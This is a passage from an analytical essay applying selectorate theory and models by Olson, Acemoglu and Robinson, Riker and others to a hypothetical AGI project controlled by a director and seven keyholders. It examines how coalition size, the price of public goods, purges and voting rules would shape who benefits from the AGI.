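A fall in the price of public goods would help outsiders much more than a proportionally equal rise in revenue. With revenue fixed at the level in the first row of the table, the leader with five supporters would provide 180 units if the price fell from 200 to just under 20. Revenue would have to rise a hundredfold to have the same effect as this tenfold fall in price. At the lower price, each dollar buys more public goods, and the coalition also prefers to take more of its reward as public goods.

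The usual prediction about small coalitions is wrong for public goods with a price of 1, because even five selfish supporters would want 5/6 of the payout (83 per cent) spent on them. The leader would keep about 31 per cent of total revenue and spend about 58 per cent on public goods.

AGI could plausibly produce many goods that are cheap to share, such as proofs, programs and vaccine recipes, but anything that used up its computing time would stay expensive. So a keyholder group might publish thousands of scientific results and still refuse to spend a week of computing time on a disease that none of its members is likely to catch.

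Cheap goods help outsiders only if outsiders can get them. An AI doctor that requires a login helps only people with accounts, whereas anyone with a laboratory can use a published recipe. Economists use the term "club good" for a benefit that many people can share but that its owners can withhold from others. Carvalho expects elites to turn some of today's public goods into club goods, and gives private research on genetic engineering and ageing as examples. He adds that scientific knowledge might not stay public. AI companies could also refuse service to people they disliked, or secretly give them a worse version, which the victims would find hard to prove.

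In selectorate theory, a leader has a motive to exclude people from a good even when including everyone would cost her nothing. A supporter who defects keeps public goods under the new leader but might lose access to goods reserved for the coalition. Restricting a good to the coalition therefore makes supporters more loyal and cheaper to satisfy. At a price of 1, with five supporters and 10,000 possible replacements, a leader keeps 31 per cent of revenue if she makes the good public and 80 per cent if she reserves it for her coalition as a lasting rule. With seven fixed seats, the figures are 11 and 45 per cent. These figures are inferences from the model and depend on the rule lasting. If everyone expected the same policy in later rounds whatever she did today, restricting the good for a single round would gain her nothing.

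So the price argument is strongest where it is hard to exclude people from a benefit. For example, a rival laboratory can often analyse a drug and copy it, and a keyholder's family is safer from an epidemic if the neighbours are vaccinated too. But access to software that runs on the project's own computers is easy to restrict person by person, and much of an AGI's work would take that form.

A director who can exclude people from using AGI can also charge them for access. If serving one more user costs almost nothing, she might make the most money by selling access cheaply to millions, much as software companies do now. That would spread the benefits even if she felt no goodwill. But this market works only while outsiders have money, and AGI threatens their wages. People who own land or shares could keep buying access for longer than people who lived by their work.

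Carvalho considers the possibility that AGI becomes cheap to build and run. Small organisations and even individuals could then have their own, and no company could threaten to cut anyone off. He thought this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but still far from certain. The best systems may still need huge amounts of computing power, governments may restrict them as a danger to national security, and the profits may move to whoever controls the most popular applications. If AGI did become cheap, the seven keyholders would control one system among many, and their private bargains would matter much less to everyone else.

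### Keyholders who have enough

With square-root utilities, people always want more, and a keyholder who owns ten houses divides the next dollar the same way as one who owns none. Real people surely stop wanting more houses and dinners at some point, and an AGI might make a few of them rich enough to reach it.

Suppose each of the five supporters wants no more private goods than she has when AGI first replaces labour in the example, about 2,760 units, and revenue then grows 104-fold. The leader has to provide about 15,300 units of public goods, which takes 43 per cent of revenue, compared with 180 units if the supporters' wants had no limit. A challenger can no longer win over her supporters with more private goods, so he offers public goods such as clean air and cures for diseases, and the leader has to match him. The loyalty norm helps her very little with this. If revenue rose further,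 the share spent on public goods would approach 100 per cent.

This result depends on whether the keyholders tire of private goods or public goods first. If they tired of public goods sooner, growth would reduce the share of the payout they wanted spent on them. For example, if supporters valued public goods by their fourth root and private goods by their square root, five supporters would want 2 per cent of a payout of 1,000 spent on public goods, but only 0.2 per cent of a payout of a million. Keyholders might tire of public goods sooner because the air in their own city can only get so clean, and they may never visit the places where it is still dirty.

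There is some evidence that wealth makes people more willing to share. Boix argues that rich people mind taxes less as their incomes rise, and so tolerate democracy more readily. He cites research by Pablo Beramendi and colleagues on sovereign countries since 1900, which found that high levels of development cancelled the harm inequality does to democratic stability. He also counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. But those rich countries also needed educated workers, so we cannot tell from the data whether elites accepted democracy because they had enough or because they depended on everyone else. Accepting a higher tax rate is also a smaller sacrifice than giving up control of something as valuable as AGI.

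In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine do not expect people in power to reach a point where they want no more. They note that international tensions have soared in recent years despite the greatest wealth in history. Rich people might want to settle Mars or excavate the oceans, and all of them would want to protect their position, which could take vast resources. This seems right about ambition but less so about consumption, because people can have enough food but will want more influence as long as their rivals keep gaining it. Whether satiation helps the public therefore depends on what the keyholders mean to do with the AGI. Five keyholders would soon have capacity to spare if they wanted only comfort, but competing projects could use all of it.

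### Fewer people to keep loyal

The calculations so far held the coalition's size fixed, but technology has in the past changed how many people a ruler needs. Drago and Laine take an example from work by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth spread to more people. In selectorate terms, the move from bronze to iron raised the minimum W a ruler needed.

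Several writers expect AI to make rulers less dependent on other people. Von Knebel reviews research suggesting that European rulers extended the vote partly to compensate citizens for military service, since most universal suffrage laws were passed around the time of major wars. Automated weapons would end that bargain. Boix mentions the possibility of a completely robotised police force. Bullock and colleagues discuss AI that takes over decisions now left to officials' judgement. Officials could then lose the power to delay orders. Carvalho points out that even a feudal lord depended on his estate steward, marshal, clerk and blacksmith. An owner with capable enough robots would need none of them.

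In one example, a ruler who depends on 300 soldiers, officials and engineers provides 368 units of public goods while she taxes people's work. When AGI replaces that work and total revenue stays the same, she provides 134. If AGI then also replaces 295 of her 300 supporters, she provides about 2.5. The first step cuts public goods by 64 per cent and the second by 98 per cent, so for a coalition of this size, losing supporters does more harm than losing taxpayers.

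In the hypothetical project, automating the engineers would leave the five keyholders' signatures as the only check. It could also weaken the director's power over the keyholders. If she used to fill empty seats from 200 senior employees and only seven people are now qualified, the fixed-seats case applies, and the keyholders gain at her expense while the public gets very little.

Forecasts that the coalition will shrink face several objections. Human talent is still a bottleneck in AI development, as von Knebel notes, and drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon. While automation remains incomplete, the last irreplaceable people may gain bargaining power because everything else depends on them. That would help only a few specialists, whom a leader can pay privately.

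AI might also spread military power widely, as iron did. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to groups outside government within two decades. Rulers would then have more people to appease, but many more people would have dangerous weapons. Bullock and colleagues consider a similar possibility on a larger scale, an "absent Leviathan", where private groups armed with AGI make the state ungovernable. A weaker state does not necessarily have a larger winning coalition, since it may instead have several small ones that fight each other.

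Drago and Laine write that the keys to power might become land, capital, resources and control over AI instead of people. But people own land and power stations, and a leader who depends on these assets has to keep their owners content. These suppliers could replace soldiers and taxpayers in the leader's coalition. The new coalition might be very small, and its members would have little personal interest in schools or hospitals that others use.

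Some regimes that depend on a small coalition still look after their people. Von Knebel thinks that elites who no longer needed workers might still fund basic services to consolidate their power, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all. Drago and Laine discuss Oman, where oil money paid for a rapid expansion of public services. But they attribute such spending to fear of revolt, and doubt that it would continue once the state could detect and defeat every threat.

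Elections are the main reason to think that W would stay large in democracies. Boix argues that governments that must win votes will respond to the damage from AI with retraining, redistribution or limits on the technology itself, and that this keeps democracy stable if the shock is not too sudden. He considers such a response highly unlikely under authoritarian rule, above all when the ruling class does not suffer from AI's effects. In the model, a leader with 5,000 supporters cuts public goods by only 6 per cent when labour loses its value, which partly supports his argument.

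Carvalho doubts that elections would survive, because elites who no longer need workers would have no reason to keep supporting democratic institutions and might dismantle them. An electoral rule binds a president only if soldiers, police and officials would refuse to serve her without the votes. If machines that obeyed her regardless replaced them, the rule would no longer bind her.

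## Who gains from widening the coalition, and when it happens

The calculations so far took the size of the winning coalition as fixed, but people can change it, and the change affects everyone in the system. A few keyholders might choose to share control of an AGI, or outsiders might force them to. The same equations show who would gain, and some ruling groups in the past have given up exclusive power.

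### What each group wants

A leader wants a small winning coalition (W), because she has fewer people to reward, and a large selectorate (S), because it gives her more potential replacements for coalition members. People outside the coalition want W to be large, both in absolute terms and relative to S, because they then get more public goods and lose less by being outside.

Each new member dilutes the private goods of existing coalition members, so widening hurts them at first. But as public goods replace private ones, a supporter has less to lose by defecting, so the leader has to spend more of her revenue to keep everyone loyal. Beyond a certain size, the gain from this extra spending outweighs the loss from dilution. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 numerical example, members' welfare falls steeply until the coalition's size, W, reaches 377, and then climbs slowly.

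The fixed-revenue example follows the same pattern. The table again assumes a selectorate of 10,000, a price of 200 for public goods and a discount factor of 0.55. Utility is in units of the square root of revenue, so a value of 0.207 is about 6.5 when revenue is 1,000. These calculations are illustrative, not published results.

| Winning coalition (W) | Leader keeps | Utility of a coalition member | Utility of an outsider |
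|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 0.207 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 74% | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| 300 | 54% | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.070 | 0.068 |

Members do worst when the coalition has about 293 supporters. With the 2008 article's discount factor of 0.5, the low point moves to 377, as the article found. The labour taxes in the article's example don't affect this low point.

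Outsiders gain each time the coalition widens, but the original five never make up what they lose. Even if all 10,000 people joined the coalition, each would get only 0.071. Revenue would have to be 8.6 times as large for the five to be as well off in a coalition of 5,000 as they were on their own.

A somewhat larger group might accept a big reform and reject a small one. A hundred supporters get 0.068 each, so they would lose if the coalition grew to 300 or 1,000 but gain a little if it grew to 5,000. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that middle-sized coalitions are unstable because their members can gain from a move in either direction, provided they keep their own places.

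Whether five supporters would do better in a coalition of 5,000 depends on how patient they are, because the leader can pay patient supporters less. They would do better in the larger coalition if their discount factor is above about 0.86. If they hold five of seven fixed seats, as in the hypothetical AGI project, the threshold rises to about 0.97.

Whether supporters gain from widening the coalition also depends on the price of public goods. At a discount factor of 0.55, five supporters with 10,000 possible replacements would gain from a coalition of 5,000 if the price fell from 200 to below about 12. Supporters holding seven fixed seats would lose at any price. Their pay is already high, so they have less to gain from a system that weakens loyalty. An AGI that made public goods very cheap might therefore lead insecure keyholders to accept sharing power, but not secure ones.

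Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that coalition members usually don't welcome a purge because few can be sure of surviving it. A supporter who was sure would favour it, since members of smaller coalitions get more. If a leader cut her coalition from 50 to 5 at random, each member would have a one in ten chance of getting 0.207 and would otherwise get 0.005. That averages 0.025, much less than the 0.080 they have now.

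A leader who wants a purge therefore has to surprise her supporters. On 22 July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called the country's leading officials to a meeting and announced a plot, which was probably fictional. He named 68 of those present as conspirators, and armed guards led them out one by one. The rest cheered. Twenty-two of the accused were later executed. The director of an AGI project might not need guards to carry out a purge if she could cancel several people's keys at the same time.

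### More keys or a broader base

A proposal to share control of an AGI might give keys to more people or make the keyholders depend on a much larger public, and these two kinds of widening are easy to confuse. The next table applies the fixed-revenue example to several rules for the hypothetical project. As in the basic case, the director loses her job if any one of the supporters she needs defects.

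| Whose support the director needs | Director keeps | Supporters' private goods | Public goods | Utility of a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 keyholders | 44% | 54% | 1.4% | 0.338 |
| 5 of 15 keyholders | 69% | 30% | 0.8% | 0.252 |
| 15 of 21 keyholders | 43% | 53% | 4.0% | 0.202 |
| All 7 keyholders | 0% | 97% | 3.4% | 0.385 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 voters | 5% | 4% | 92% | 0.070 |

Adding keyholders without raising the number of approvals required makes everyone but the director worse off. The larger pool of replacements lets her pay the five less, and she also spends less on the public.

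If the number of approvals required rises in proportion to the number of keyholders, from five of seven to fifteen of twenty-one, public goods nearly triple but still take only 4 per cent of revenue, because fifteen people are almost as easy to pay privately as five. Even a rule of fifty out of seventy would raise the figure only to 12 per cent. In all these cases the keyholders answer to nobody, so the director has to satisfy only them.

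The keyholders would probably like a unanimity rule, because the director could no longer play them off against each other. Each of the five would gain, as would the two she now leaves out, and the public would get a little more too. The model does not include the obvious drawback that any one keyholder could then stop the project from doing anything.

Most of the benefit to outsiders comes from the last row, where the director has to satisfy thousands of people. A project could approach this result without issuing thousands of keys if voters chose the seven keyholders and could dismiss them. Each keyholder would then, like a leader, have a winning coalition of her own to please. She would have to weigh any private payment for her approval against the risk of losing her seat.

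This only works if voters can find out what a keyholder approved and can remove her while it still matters. A keyholder who serves one long term and decides in secret can deal with the director as if she had no voters. Seven keyholders whom millions of people can watch and dismiss may therefore serve the public better than seventy who hold their keys for life. This is an inference from the theory. The model has only one level of leader and supporters, so it cannot predict how much influence voters would keep when they act through keyholders.

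### The threat of revolt

One reason a leader might agree to depend on more people is fear of an uprising. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's full model, people who are unhappy with the government can revolt, and they are more likely to succeed when there are more public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which help people to organise.

In the article's example, revolt threatens only leaders with between 39 and 662 supporters. When a leader has fewer than 39, people have good reason to rebel but can hardly organise, and when she has more than 662, they could organise but are content enough not to rebel. Between these sizes, a leader who ignored the threat would face a revolt, so she has to change her policy. She can cut public goods to the level that a leader with 39 supporters provides, which makes a revolt less likely to succeed, or raise them to the level that a leader with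 662 provides, which makes people less inclined to rebel.

The leader prefers to cut public goods if she has 494 or fewer supporters, although both her supporters and the outsiders would rather she raised them. Cutting public goods shrinks the economy and her tax revenue. But private goods then make up a larger share of what her supporters get, so they fear exclusion more and she can pay them less.

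Free resources make this worse. Outsiders get little of an oil fortune under a small coalition and would get much more under a large one, so they have more reason to rebel. Meanwhile, the leader depends less on the taxes she would lose by suppressing the outsiders. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's simulations, more free resources typically exposed a wider range of leaders to revolt and made them more likely to respond with cuts.

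A director with five supporters is far below the lower limit of 39. With the article's discount factor of 0.5, the public goods she provides fall from about 182 units to 2 when AGI replaces taxed labour and revenue stays the same. By the article's formula, this cuts a revolt's chance of success from 19 per cent to about 1 per cent. This probably overstates the change in one respect, because the model treats all public goods as helpful to rebels, whereas a real director could publish cures for diseases and still ban public meetings.

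The formula also assumes that rebels face a government run by people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in their 2022 article that crowds have little chance unless the ruler's coalition at least stays neutral, because the coalition commands the police and the army. In 2019, weeks of protest in Algeria and Sudan convinced powerful members of each ruler's coalition that he had become a liability, and they removed him.

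If an AGI did the policing, protesters would have to convince the people who control it. In the hypothetical project, they would need three keyholders to refuse, which would leave the director with only four of the five approvals she needs. Three people may be easier to persuade than an army, but soldiers often come from the same neighborhoods as the protesters, while keyholders might live far away and know nobody in the crowd.

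Strikes would lose much of their force as well. A general strike can paralyse a government that needs workers, though Bueno de Mesquita and Smith quote the strategist Edward Luttwak's warning that strikers eventually run out of food and fuel. If AGI did nearly all the production, the government would still have supplies when the strikers ran out. Outsiders might still damage power lines, get help from another country or appeal to the keyholders' consciences. The model includes none of these, and no one yet knows how much pressure they would create together. The public has leverage while the AGI still depends on human engineers and guards, but it may later lose that leverage.

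The 2022 article also uses data on 162 countries to test how governments respond to danger. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith first estimated each leader's risk of a revolution or coup from factors such as protests, economic growth and the leader's health. They then looked at how the size of the winning coalition, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changed over three years. Leaders at high risk of a revolution tended to widen their coalitions, while those at high risk of a coup tended to narrow them.

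The effects were small. Coalitions widened by about 0.014 when the estimated risk of revolution was ten percentage points higher, and narrowed by about 0.039 when the risk of a coup was ten points higher. The risks are also rough estimates, and protests or a weak economy could change a country's institutions in ways that don't depend on its leader's fear. The result about coups is more worrying for an AGI project, because a director who suspected her keyholders of plotting would have a reason to rely on fewer of them, and by then she might have little to fear from the public.

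### Votes granted out of fear

The best-known account of why elites share power starts from the same fear. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why the ruling classes of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Their model has a rich elite and a poor majority, and in some years the poor can carry out a revolution. The elite can calm them by giving them either money or the vote.

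The difficulty with money is that the elite can stop paying as soon as the danger has passed. If revolutionary moments are rare, the poor know that they will get very little, and they revolt unless they receive the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves from then on. If such moments are common, the elite will have to keep paying anyway. The poor can then trust its promises, so the elite can keep power. Oddly, a well-organised opposition can make democracy less likely. (Anyone who needs the model's exact conditions should also read the correction that Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted under the same title.)

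Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is Britain. Riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". More riots, in Hyde Park in 1866, came shortly before the act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 to 2.52 million. Germany had the strongest socialist party in Europe, and its rulers introduced a welfare state while keeping real power until 1919. They think the German case fits their result about well-organised opponents.

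Later research gives the theory some support. *Workers of the World, Unite!* uses revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how much each European elite had to fear between 1820 and 1938, and reports strong support for the idea that such fear led to wider voting rights. Aidt and Franck found that the causes of the 1832 act were more complicated. Political violence affected the 1831 election, which reformers needed to win, but the members of Parliament who then voted on the bill responded to peaceful meetings, demonstrations and petitions.

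Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that this model does not let the elite buy off only some of the poor. A real ruler might give jobs to the leaders of a protest and ignore everyone else. An AGI project could easily do the same by offering a few organisers early access to a medical treatment.

If AGI eventually makes revolt hopeless, the public's threat to revolt is only temporary. A developer might promise the public a generous share of future profits, but the public could not enforce that promise once it was powerless. By Acemoglu and Robinson's logic, the public should ask for a share of control instead. But their model assumes that nobody can take the vote back once the elite has granted it. If the director could later cancel the public's share of control over an AGI, that share would be worth no more than a promise of money.

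Acemoglu and Robinson point out that giving the vote to only some of the poor commits the elite to nothing if the poor remain a minority of voters. Similarly, adding two public representatives to an AGI project's seven keyholders would commit the original seven to nothing if the project still required only five approvals, because the seven could provide those themselves.

### Elites who wanted better government

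An elite might also share power even if it fears no one. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that a small electorate encourages politicians to buy votes with favours, which can leave many members of the elite worse off than if everyone could vote.

Round numbers can illustrate their simplest example. Half the citizens form an elite, and only they can vote. Every citizen owns one unit of money. The government can tax all of it and either provide a public good worth 3 units to each citizen or give the money to chosen voters. Two parties compete, and the second makes its promise after hearing the first party's.

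When only the elite votes, the second party can defeat a promise of the public good by offering slightly more than 3 to two thirds of the elite and nothing to anyone else. When everyone votes, the same money reaches only a third of the voters, so that offer no longer wins, and both parties promise the public good. Two thirds of the elite are then about as well off as before, and the other third gets 3 instead of nothing.

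In the full model, the elite is divided. Politicians concentrate their favours on the voters who are easiest to win over, and the rest of the elite want a larger electorate because they get little from the present one. Most of the elite want reform if public goods are valuable enough, but all of them oppose it if public goods are worthless, since newcomers would only take a share of the money.

Lizzeri and Persico apply this to British cities. Industrial towns grew so fast that life expectancy in the large provincial ones was only 29 years in the 1830s, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Rich and poor caught the same diseases, so the urban middle class had its own reasons to want sewers and clean water. Voting rights widened over the century, and local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent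 in 1890. Much of the local spending went to public health. Spending on poor relief fell over the same period, which is hard to explain if the elite widened the vote mainly to hand over money.

The two accounts are less opposed than they look. Acemoglu and Robinson note that taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, so redistribution may have come later. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may have played a part, and claim only that reform could have happened without it.

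Their argument is harder to apply to seven keyholders. In the example, the public good has to be worth more to each member of the elite than an equal share of all the money. That share is only 2 units when the elite is half the population, but it is a seventh of everything the AGI produces when the elite is seven people. Few public goods would be worth that much to one person, though protection from a deadly epidemic might be. And if the director's five supporters wanted such a good that badly, she would provide it to please them without widening the group.

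The two keyholders she leaves out would be the most likely to push for reform. But the five she favours outnumber them and could block any change that needs a majority.

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* places this account among theories in which elites widen the vote only when they cannot pay for a valuable public project themselves. AGI would weaken that motive too, because a group that controlled enough machines would not need contributions from taxpayers or investors, except perhaps for land and energy.

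Moral conviction sometimes matters as well. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the extension of the vote to British women mostly to changing values, and note that it had little effect on redistribution from rich to poor. Lizzeri and Persico cite research showing that American states with proportionally fewer women gave them the vote earlier. Elites seem to admit newcomers most easily when they lose little by doing so. Keyholders might therefore willingly add a few public representatives but resist any change that would let the public overrule them.

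### Setting the rule before the keys have value

People are more likely to accept a broad rule before they know who will benefit from a narrow one. Suppose the staff and backers of an unfinished AGI project have to choose between giving power to five of seven permanent keyholders and giving it to a majority of 10,000 voters. In the fixed-revenue example, even a purely selfish person would prefer the broad rule if she put her chance of being one of the favoured five at less than about 18 per cent. In a project with hundreds of senior people, nearly all of them would put their chances lower than that.

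Once the five know who they are, revenue under the broad rule would have to be about 23 times as large to compensate them. The director would also lose, since her share would fall from 44 to 5 per cent. The amount at stake would grow with the value of the AGI, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that leaders with large free resources have a huge incentive to engineer a small coalition. So people who would have agreed to share power early on might work hard to avoid it later.

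An early rule is useful only if it survives this pressure. If five keyholders can amend the charter, they can also remove the voters from it. To prevent this, an amendment would need the consent of the people who stand to lose from it, and the AGI itself would have to reject orders that broke the rule.

Deciding too soon is also risky. Nobody yet knows how much an AGI's public goods will cost or who will be fit to oversee it, and the people who write the first rules may write them to benefit themselves. A charter that gave seven founders permanent seats, for example, would make later reform harder, because keyholders with fixed seats lose more from widening than those whom the director can replace. It might be better to keep the seats temporary until a broader group can agree on how to fill them.

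## Other models of small ruling groups

The selectorate model has a leader, a rival who might replace her, and supporters who care only about what they receive. Other models drop one or more of these assumptions. In some, a small ruling group does more for the public than the selectorate model predicts, and in others the group turns on its own members.

### Rulers with a stake in everything

A selfish ruler may look after a country because he profits from what its people produce. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, discusses Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. When roving bandits take whatever they find, people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down can collect more by taxing people regularly,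 so he gains from keeping order, forbidding murder and providing other public goods that raise taxable income enough to justify the expense.

Olson calls this an encompassing interest, and its strength depends on the ruler's share of any extra income. A ruler who collects a third of it will spend on public goods until the last dollar adds only three dollars to national income. Any further spending would cost him more than he got back, although society would still gain.

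Members of a ruling majority have a larger stake in the economy than an autocrat does, because they earn wages and profits as well as controlling taxes. McGuire and Olson (1996) prove in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that such a majority takes less from everyone else than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of market income, it takes nothing and provides the ideal level of public goods.

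In the labour-tax example used earlier, a ruler who collects half of any extra output and has no supporters to please provides 156 units of public goods. Output net of costs is highest at 625 units. A majority that collected the same tax and also earned 60 per cent of after-tax income would receive 80 per cent of any extra output, and would want 400 units even if it considered only its income.

If an AGI did all the work and the keyholders owned everything it produced, they would have the largest possible stake in output and would pay for anything that raised it by more than its cost. But Olson's ruler protects his subjects because they produce his income. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher who sold the herd to grow wheat would water the wheat instead. The keyholders would still have an encompassing interest in output, but it would lead them to protect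 power stations and computer chips rather than people.

How long the ruler expects to keep his stake also matters. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects a short reign gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield before he leaves. A director who expected to lose her job within a year might likewise use the AGI for quick returns and neglect safety testing. The selectorate model omits this drawback of making a leader easy to remove.

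Dividing the ownership can weaken the incentive too. If each of seven keyholders owned a seventh of the output and decided alone what to contribute, each would stop contributing once another dollar added only seven dollars to the total. With the numbers above, they would together provide about 13 units instead of 625. Olson expects small groups to avoid this problem fairly often, because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit and can make her cooperation depend on everyone else's. So seven keyholders could probably manage their common interests well, whether or not outsiders shared those interests.

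### A board without a leader

An AGI project might be run by seven keyholders who vote on what the system does, with no director. The keyholders would bargain directly with one another. No leader would have to outbid a challenger, and a keyholder who changed sides wouldn't have to worry about whom a new leader would keep.

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that people who compete for a fixed prize form coalitions just large enough to win, because every extra member takes a share and adds nothing. If the AGI's output is worth $1,000 and the keyholders want only money, five of the seven would take $200 each and leave the other two with nothing, rather than split it equally and get about $143 each.

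The deal among the five is fragile because the two losers can offer three of the winners $220 each and keep $170 each for themselves. The two keyholders left out of this new deal can then make a similar offer. As long as any five can decide and nobody has a veto, some group of five can always find a division that gives each of its members more. Only something outside the bargaining can settle the division, such as friendship, a habit of sharing equally or a rule about who makes proposals.

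David Baron and John Ferejohn (1989) modelled such a rule. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and if the vote fails, the draw is repeated. Suppose a proposal needs five votes out of seven and nobody minds waiting. The proposer offers four others a seventh of the money each, the average they could expect if they refused, and keeps the remaining 43 per cent. The director in the selectorate model keeps almost the same share, 44 per cent. If one permanent chair made every proposal, she could keep nearly everything, because the others would never get a turn to propose.

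None of this makes much difference to outsiders. With the square-root utilities and public-goods price of 200 used earlier, five selfish keyholders who share everything among themselves would want to spend 2.4 per cent of it on public goods, and seven would want to spend 3.4 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent when there was a director. Removing the director makes the keyholders richer but removes the one person who could have spent a large surplus on the public.

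### Whether the group would purge itself

Five keyholders who can outvote two may also be able to expel them. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) ask which ruling groups are stable against such expulsions. In their model, everyone wants to belong to the ruling group and wants it to be as small as possible. Members cannot make binding promises, and nobody returns after being expelled. Some groups hold together only because members who help expel others might be expelled next.

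The same reasoning applies to the seven keyholders. Suppose an expulsion always needs five sevenths of the members who remain, rounded up:

- A group of three is stable, because an expulsion needs all three votes, including the victim's.
- A group of four is unstable, because three members can expel the fourth and are then safe.
- A group of five is stable. An expulsion needs four votes and would leave an unstable group of four, so whoever expected to go next would vote against it.
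- The full group of seven is unstable, because five members can expel two and are then safe.

The result is the same if the charter keeps the requirement at five votes however few members remain.

Small changes in the voting rule can determine whether a ruling group removes some of its members. Under a simple majority with equal votes, a group of seven keyholders would shrink to four. But if the most senior member present had a casting vote, all seven would be safe. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin find a similar pattern in groups that decide by simple majority and whose members have nearly, but not exactly, equal power. Groups of one, three, seven and fifteen are stable, but groups of intermediate sizes are not.

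In the selectorate model, the five would have a further reason to expel the other two. With no spare keyholders, the director would have to pay out all the revenue, and each supporter's utility would rise by about a third. An outside body that promptly filled empty seats would remove this motive.

### Keyholders with power of their own

In the selectorate model, a supporter risks losing her privileges when the leader falls. Jessica Weeks, who studies how dictatorships behave in military disputes, objects that many regimes don't work this way. Members of a ruling party or military council often keep their positions under the next leader, so they can remove the current one more easily. The assumption fits better where the leader personally controls careers and can stop the elite from organising.

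The model can accommodate this objection if a defector's actual chance of keeping her place replaces W/S. The director keeps 44 per cent of revenue when that chance is 5/7, 20 per cent when it is nine in ten, and nothing when it is certain. But public goods rise only from 1.4 to 1.9 and then 2.4 per cent of revenue, because they are always 2.4 per cent of what the director pays out. Independent keyholders would therefore weaken the director without helping the public much, unless they also wanted different things from one another. This is why Gallagher and Hanson's point about who belongs to a coalition matters.

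Independent supporters also have to be willing to use their power. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), describes dictators who share power only because their allies might overthrow them. The allies cannot see everything the dictator does, and a coup might fail, so they tend to tolerate small power grabs. Each one makes him stronger, until they can no longer remove him.

Three keyholders in the hypothetical project can block a task by refusing to approve it. Refusing is much safer than staging a coup, so they might object to violations that a general would ignore. But they need to know about every task the AGI performs. If the director could run a few tasks in secret, she might use the results to bypass the keys altogether. Adding more keyholders might not help, because each could leave it to someone else to confront her.

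A leader sometimes gains from having supporters who can remove her. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) argues that a new leader who answers to nobody can recruit little help, because she may refuse to reward her supporters once she has won. Her promises become believable if her supporters can act together to bring her down when she cheats one of them. The founder of an AGI project might accept a strong board for this reason while she still needs investors and engineers. Once the AGI could replace them, she would have less reason to keep the board.

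Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, argue that supporters with a secure position can also improve policy. An autocracy performs well when its selectorate removes bad leaders, which it will do only if its own power doesn't depend too much on one person. They found that successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. They also present evidence from leaders who died of natural causes, which suggests that selectorates in the successful cases could choose a successor without losing power. These findings fit the theory but don't prove it, because a country that is already doing well may find it easier to change leaders.

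Their argument makes permanent seats look better than the selectorate model does, but only if the keyholders judge the director by results that outsiders also care about. Safety is the clearest example. If an AGI accident could kill everyone, no private payment would compensate the keyholders for it, so they would have good reason to dismiss a reckless director. They would have much less reason to dismiss one who ran the system safely but gave its benefits only to them.

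VoxEU's *What can we learn from successful autocracies?* applies the argument to divided countries, where elections may reward leaders for serving a faction instead of the general interest. A single faction can still discipline bad leaders there if its hold on power is secure. Seven keyholders from the same faction might therefore supervise a director better than seven rivals would, but they might also agree more easily to neglect everyone else.

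Directors might also behave worse once keyholders know them well. Gilli and Li (2021) propose an explanation for why dictators' policies often get worse over time, based on what the selectorate knows about the dictator. One plausible reason is that a new leader has to impress supporters who are still judging him, and gains less from good behaviour once they have made up their minds. Fixed terms for directors might limit the problem, though they would also reduce each director's stake in the future.

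### Fear of a purge

A leader might try to control independent supporters by frightening them. But if supporters fear a purge as much as they fear a new leader, they face the equal uncertainty that Zeilberger describes, and the leader has to concede more to them. This effect weakens as the coalition grows.

Repression therefore raises the amount a leader must pay for loyalty, even though the leader may use it to prevent plots. Zeilberger adds that supporters who expect to survive may tolerate purges, or even stir up trouble in their own ranks, because the leader has to pay the survivors more. In a small coalition, the extra payments would be mostly private goods. Zeilberger accepts that the rule of Stalin or Idi Amin seems to contradict the prediction that purges also bring more public goods.

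Baturo and Olar argue that dismissals in autocratic regimes weaken the elite but create conflict that threatens the ruler's survival, while reshuffles make it hard for the elite to organise and still leave its members with a stake in the regime. Rotating the keyholders between duties might similarly let a director disrupt plots without dismissing anyone.

The director could also appoint obedient keyholders. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on why dictators hire loyalists for posts that require competence. A charter that protected keyholders from dismissal but let the director appoint them could still produce a board that rarely opposed her.

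### Keyholders who care about other people

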